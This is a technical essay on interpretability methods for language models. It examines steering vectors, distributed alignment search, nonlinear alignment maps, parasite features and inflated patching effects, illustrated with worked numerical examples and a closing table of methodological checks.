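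Venkatesh and Kurapath inferred the null space of *J* from the variance of activations rather than measuring it. They collected activations for 200 prompts, found appreciable variance along about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 of Qwen's 2,048, and treated the rest as null. But 200 activation vectors can vary in at most 200 dimensions, so this method would classify at least 95% of Llama's dimensions as null whatever later layers did with them. It also does not distinguish dormant directions from disconnected ones. In the three-unit network, *h*₂ never varies, but changing it has twice as much effect on the output as changing *h*₃. Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that they did not verify that the null space they inferred from activations coincides with that of *J*.

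One study steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness. It derived each steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and scored the generated text with separate classifiers. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the study's threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

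This shows only that the trait score hardly changed; the outputs may still have differed in other ways. For example, if we steer the two-unit layer by (1,1), then adding (1,−1) changes the tense but not the sentiment score. The added vectors also had length one, which may be small compared with the steering vectors. Some other results were larger. For two traits, the average over 50 random directions exceeded the threshold in at least one model, and when Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the kind of prompt, some differences reached about 0.7. They attribute the largest differences to noisy classifiers.

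They also compared each steering vector with the leading principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with one or the other changed the trait score by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Because the comparison is only between the two vectors, it cannot rule out that neither had much effect. The similar scores would be striking if both vectors changed the trait substantially.

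A test on the models' raw output scores gives evidence against equivalence. This time the added vector was as long as the steering vector. If it lay in the null space, adding it would not change the scores. It changed Qwen's scores by 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, and Llama's by 54% to 84%. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more. But the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length, so from length alone we would expect the added vector to change the scores about 0.71 times as much as the replacement did. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and somewhat lower for Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68.

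A weaker version of the conclusion does not need their premise. If we treat a trait score as a smooth function of the activations, one prompt tests only one direction to first order. With 100 prompts, small changes in at least 3,996 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions therefore have no first-order effect on any of the scores. This limit comes from the test rather than the model. Joshi and colleagues similarly hold that a successful intervention supports a claim about its effect under the tested conditions, but not that it has found *the* mechanism. Measuring more outputs can narrow the choice. In the two-unit layer, any vector (1,1) + *c*(1,−1) raises sentiment by 1, but if we also require tense to stay the same, only (1,1) remains.

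## How much freedom may the search for a feature have?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can only rotate a layer's activations before it swaps some of the coordinates. This works if each variable has its own direction or flat subspace, but a rotation would miss a variable that the network stored in some other way. We could allow the search a richer *alignment map*, the invertible function that turns activations into the variables we swap. But a flexible enough map can produce the expected outputs whatever the network computes.

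### Two variables in one direction

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite several findings that favour richer maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. For example, Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item and carry a single state forward, can store the sequence by magnitude, so that an item's position determines the size of its contribution to the state rather than the direction.

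A small example shows why this defeats a linear map. Let item A contribute (1,0) and item B contribute (0,1), and shrink the second item's contribution to a tenth:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

Changing the first item from A to B always adds (−1, 1), and changing the second always adds (−0.1, 0.1). These displacements point in the same direction and differ only in length, like the digits of a decimal number. The four states lie on one line in the order shown, so no threshold on a weighted sum can separate the sequences that end in A from those that end in B. A linear swap cannot copy the second item alone either, because anything it copies along the line also includes the first item. A nonlinear map could separate the two items.

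Steering would still work in this code if we added exactly the right amount. But the length of the vector, not its direction, determines which variable we change.

### A direction may hold only within a region

Length also matters in ordinary feedforward networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a ReLU unit is either on or off. Each on/off pattern of the later units corresponds to a flat-sided region of activation space, called a *polytope*. Inside one polytope, the rest of the network computes a single linear map plus a constant, so a direction has the same effect everywhere in that polytope but may have a different effect in the next.

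Suppose the later layers add the two units of our layer to get *z*, and score a sentence as praise by

ReLU(*z*) − 3 ReLU(*z* − 3).

For "The film was wonderful", at (2,0), the score is 2. Doubling the activations to (4,0) lowers it to 1, and tripling them gives −3, so the network would classify the sentence as a complaint. Moving along (1,1) raises the score when *z* is below 3 but lowers it when *z* is above 3, because the second ReLU is then on.

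Black and colleagues saw something similar in an image classifier. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network's answer changed to "cheetah". They do not want to abandon directions, and they note that the new category is often related to the old one, as it is here. Their complaint is that the usual hypothesis does not specify the range within which a direction keeps its meaning. (The effect of scaling also depends on thresholds other than zero. In a ReLU network without constants, doubling one layer's activations only doubles the outputs.)

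Polytopes describe such a network exactly, but their number grows exponentially with the number of units, and Black and colleagues admit that they are much harder to reason about than directions. Later work on interventions addresses the question of range in another form. According to *Parasite Features*, the 2025 paper on divergent representations distinguishes two kinds of departure from a network's normal states: harmless ones, which use dimensions that do not affect the output, and pernicious ones, which push the network into states it does not normally reach.

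### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

If variables can share a direction or change their meaning between regions, it seems reasonable to let the alignment map bend. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any limit on the bending, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. They assume that:

1. the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
2. different inputs give different states in every layer;
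3. from every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, with a unit to spare in each layer;
5. the network gives the right answer on every input.

They consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore the limited precision of computers. The third can fail when a model has many more tokens than dimensions, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

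The two-unit layer can illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the network outputs only sentiment, which it gets from the sign of half the sum of the units. A needlessly indirect algorithm could give the same output. It stores the tense *t*, separately works out whether sentiment and tense agree, which is the product *st*, and multiplies the two. Since *t* is 1 or −1, *t* × *st* = *s*, so the algorithm classifies every sentence correctly. But switching its stored tense reverses its answer, while the network's output does not depend on tense.

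A linear map that swaps one coordinate cannot fit this algorithm. In praise, changing the stored tense must lower sentiment whether the change is from past to present or from present to past, but a linear swap pushes in opposite directions for these two changes.

An unrestricted map can fit it by acting as a lookup table. Number the sentences 1 (past praise), 2 (present praise), 3 (past complaint) and 4 (present complaint), and let the map turn each sentence's state into its number written twice, so that (2,0) becomes (1,1). We treat the first number as the stored tense and swap it:

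| Source | Base | Pair after the swap | Algorithm's answer | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present praise | Past praise | (2, 1) | complaint | (−3, −3) |
| Past complaint | Past praise | (3, 1) | praise | (3, 3) |
| Past praise | Present complaint | (1, 4) | praise | (4, 4) |

No sentence produces the pair (2,1), so we can assign it any unused state that leads the network to the algorithm's answer. We can work out that answer because the pair identifies both sentences. There are 12 mixed pairs and infinitely many unused states, so every swap gives the algorithm's answer. The network contributes only its last step, the sign of the sum.

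The general proof does this layer by layer, giving each new coordinate a complete code for the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than texts. The spare coordinate records what the swaps have not changed. The proof then assigns every mixture of codes an unused state that produces the right output. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

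### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained model

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps. They used *reversible networks*, in which every layer can be undone exactly, of different sizes, and compared them with rotations and with swaps of individual units.

They first repeated the equality experiment that introduced DAS. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair for equality fitted much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, as in the original work. With a ten-layer reversible map, it fitted nearly perfectly at every layer, so the linear result alone does not show that the equality variables are located early in the network. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

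No kind of map did better than chance on the algorithm that stores the first object itself, which DAS had also failed to fit. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, because further tests suggested that the hidden states did contain the object's identity. So a particular search can fail to find a perfect map even when one exists.

Their second experiment used Pythia language models and the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues studied in GPT-2. The hypothesised variable is whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, yet Sutter and colleagues could also fit the algorithm to smaller models, and to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. Oddly, the two smallest models fitted less well after training than before it.

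An untrained model can get a perfect score because the swap changes its state. Without the swap, the model answers at random, but a flexible map can send each swapped state to one that happens to produce the right name. The map has then learned the task, and the model only converts the state it is given into a name.

In the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to solve the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every step. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this is evidence of a linear variable, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so these maps may learn part of the task as well.

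The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that a linear map may miss variables that the network uses, while an unrestricted one will find variables that it does not use. Researchers who work with probes had the same argument about how complex a probe may be and never settled it.

The perfect scores are less alarming because the learned map had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. The map had evidently learned about particular names rather than the order of names in general.

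### Several algorithms for one network

Limiting the map does not make the algorithm unique. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several of the network's subspaces.

This can happen even with plain units and no map. Suppose three units hold *a*, *b* and *c*, each 1 or −1, and the network outputs the product *abc*. One algorithm multiplies *a* and *b* first, then multiplies the result by *c*. Another multiplies *b* and *c* first. To test the first algorithm, we copy the values of units 1 and 2 from a source input. The output becomes *a*′*b*′*c*, which matches the algorithm's prediction. To test the second, we copy units 2 and 3 and get *ab*′*c*′, which also matches.

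Both algorithms score 100%, and every swap produces a state that some ordinary input also produces. But this layer has not multiplied anything yet, so the swaps show only that units 1 and 2 together determine *ab*, not that the network computes *ab* as a step.

### Parasite features

A linear map cannot hold a lookup table, but *Parasite Features* shows that it can still connect two directions that are unrelated in the network. The *discriminative direction* separates the inputs into two groups, and moving the state along the *steering direction* changes the output. A *parasite feature* uses the difference between inputs along the discriminative direction to push the state along the steering direction.

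To see how, write a swap of one coordinate after an invertible linear map as

*h*′ = *h*_base + [*r*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base)]*v*, with *r*ᵀ*v* = 1.

The vector *r* measures how the two inputs differ, and *v* sets the direction in which that difference is applied. Suppose unit 1 records the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and unit 2 records its number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). The verb depends only on unit 2. "The man" is (−1,−1) and "the woman" is (1,−1), so both take a singular verb.

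To test the false hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs, we choose *r* = (1,0) and *v* = (1,1). The two subjects differ by 2 along *r*, so copying from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2(1,1) and gives (1,1). The verb becomes plural, as the false hypothesis predicts. We could not catch the mistake by looking for abnormal states, because (1,1) is the ordinary state for "the women". In the three-unit example of the last section, by contrast, the misleading direction relied on a unit that is always 0 in normal states.

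A rotation is safer because it has to use one unit-length direction as both *r* and *v*, but it can still fail. If that direction makes an angle *θ* with the gender axis, the swap raises unit 2 by 2 cos *θ* sin *θ* = sin 2*θ*, which is at most 1. That moves "the man" from −1 to at most 0, the border between singular and plural. If the gender values were −2 and 2, the swap could raise unit 2 by up to 2, enough for the parasite to work.

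*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever the discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups that are tight enough relative to the distance between them and to the push needed to change the output. Rotations can also work, under stricter conditions.

### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

The researchers tried the gender hypothesis on Pythia-1B, which handles ordinary agreement in gender and number well. They learned a rotation, followed by an invertible linear map on only two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped the first of the two. Swapping between masculine and feminine subjects changed the odds of singular against plural verbs strongly in many layers, most of all in layer 4. Pure rotations also had some effect, but a less consistent one. (The theorem does not strictly cover this task, since it needs a network that already gives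 the algorithm's answers, and Pythia correctly uses singular verbs after "the woman".)

The second case is more worrying because a published benchmark had proposed its variable as plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender determines number. To add two-digit numbers, a model might store whether the ones digits add up to more than 9, and carry a one if they do. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and gives 91. If we copy "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this computation, the answer should become 81.

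Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such problems. Searches using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in the model, but a search using the slightly richer map found one that controlled the answer with high accuracy, which peaked in layer 20. Three further tests suggest that this variable is a parasite.

The first is geometric. The researchers moved states to points across the learned two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed at each point. Sums with and without a carry were well separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only along the other, at right angles to the first. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects each lay inside the region that produces their own verb form. The right angle itself should count for little, because another linear map of the plane would change it. A better test is whether the boundary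 between outputs runs between the two groups of inputs, since no invertible map can change that.

In the second test, they removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13, so the learned plane mattered slightly more than a random one, but the model could clearly add without it. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model does not carry the one in this plane, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

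I think the third test is the most convincing. The researchers kept the carry as the difference between inputs but asked for a different effect on the answer, such as adding or subtracting 3. They succeeded for every number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible algorithm for addition adds 3 when there is a carry, so if the method can fit 3 as easily as 10, we learn very little from its fitting 10.

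*Parasite Features* claims only that this search did not find a carry variable. The model may still have one, perhaps nonlinear.

### When a part does more than the whole

Parasites raise the question of how large an effect we should expect from a swap. *Whose Effect Is It?* proposes comparing every learned swap with *whole-state patching*, which copies the entire state at the same place and involves no learning. In published results, swapping part of the state often has a larger effect than copying all of it, although one would expect the effect to be at most as large. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

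The explanation needs only a little algebra. Let *Δ* be the difference between the source and base states, and let *g* be the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output score to each coordinate. To first order, copying the whole state changes the score by *g*ᵀ*Δ*. Copying only the component along a direction *d* of length one changes it by

(*g*ᵀ*d*)(*d*ᵀ*Δ*).

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives *g*ᵀ*Δ* again. So the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, and one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together have a negative effect.

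Take *Δ* = (1,0) and *g* = (1,1). The direction halfway between the two vectors has the largest effect:

| Copied | Change in the state | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.92, 0.38) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two inputs have the same second coordinate. The first part raises this coordinate by 0.354, which increases the score, and the second part lowers the coordinate by the same amount. Omitting the second part therefore creates an effect that the real difference between the inputs does not have.

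The excess grows with the angle between *Δ* and *g*. If all input pairs share one sensitivity direction, the largest effect of a single direction is ½(1 + 1/cos *θ*) times the effect of the whole state, where *θ* is now the angle between the average change in the state and the sensitivity direction. This ratio is 1.2 at 45 degrees and 3.4 at 80. At 90 degrees the whole state has no effect but a part of it still does, as in the three-unit example.

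DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the expected answer even after the effect has passed that of the real source input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on short film reviews, the learned direction in the last state moved the score three times as far as swapping the whole review did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

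The researchers then changed only the objective, so that it penalised any deviation from the effect of the real source input. This brought the learned effects in the last state before the output close to the real ones across fourteen models. Inside the networks, ordinary DAS had produced larger effects than whole-state patching in most places, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A similar change to the objective removed most of this excess.

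Changing a single direction often, but not always, has more effect than exchanging the input. On a naming task with twenty names, even the strongest single direction had less. Copying the whole state at only some positions in a sentence can also have more effect than exchanging the input. In Pythia-410M, copying the states at the adjective and the verb produced about 120% of the effect of exchanging the complete input. A learned direction therefore has to be compared with the whole state at the same positions.

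An inflated effect does not prove that a direction is wrong, and removing the excess is not enough to identify the right one. In the numerical example, two directions have an effect of exactly 1: the displacement (1,0), along which the inputs differ, and the readout (1,1)/√2, to which the output is most sensitive. An objective that targets an effect of 1 scores them equally.

### What each safeguard can rule out

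These papers suggest several checks on a learned feature, and each detects a different kind of mistake.

| Safeguard | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted map | Lookup tables | Parasites, and variables that the network stores nonlinearly |
| Comparison with the whole state | Effects that the real source input does not have | Mistakes about variables that should change only part of the answer |
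| Ablation | Directions that the model does not need | Parasites that include a direction it does need |
| New words or names | Memorised examples | Parasites that rely on a general concept |
| Deliberately wrong algorithms | Maps that can fit nonsense | A choice between several algorithms that all fit |

Comparing the result with what happens when the whole state is copied would expose the gender parasite immediately. Copying the whole state from "the woman" into "the man" leaves the verb singular, so the plural verb cannot come from the real difference between the subjects. The comparison is less useful for the carry, because no two sums differ only in the carry. Copying the whole state from 18 + 11 would make the model answer 29, while the hypothesis predicts 81.

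Ablation can mislead in the opposite way. Removing the plane that contains both gender and number breaks verb agreement, and someone who believed the gender hypothesis could take this as confirmation. The carry experiment avoided this problem only because Llama's addition hardly depended on either direction in that plane.

Testing on new words caught the maps that had memorised names, but it would not catch every spurious one. Another experiment with Llama linked a review's subject, food or entertainment, to whether the model called the review positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives that had not occurred in training, the link still raised the probability of the intended label relative to the other by a factor of 37. The difference between food and entertainment extends to new words, but it has nothing to do with whether a review is positive or negative.

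Fitting deliberately wrong algorithms is an easy check that works for any kind of map. If the search fits them as well as it fits the hypothesis being tested, its success is not evidence for that hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case, using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear code and otherwise making some explicit trade-off between accuracy and complexity. That seems sensible, but the independent reason has to come from evidence other than the swaps.

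The three units that hold *a*, *b* and *c* would pass every check in the table under either order of multiplication. We would have to look for *ab* or *bc* in later layers to find out which product the network computes first, if it computes either.
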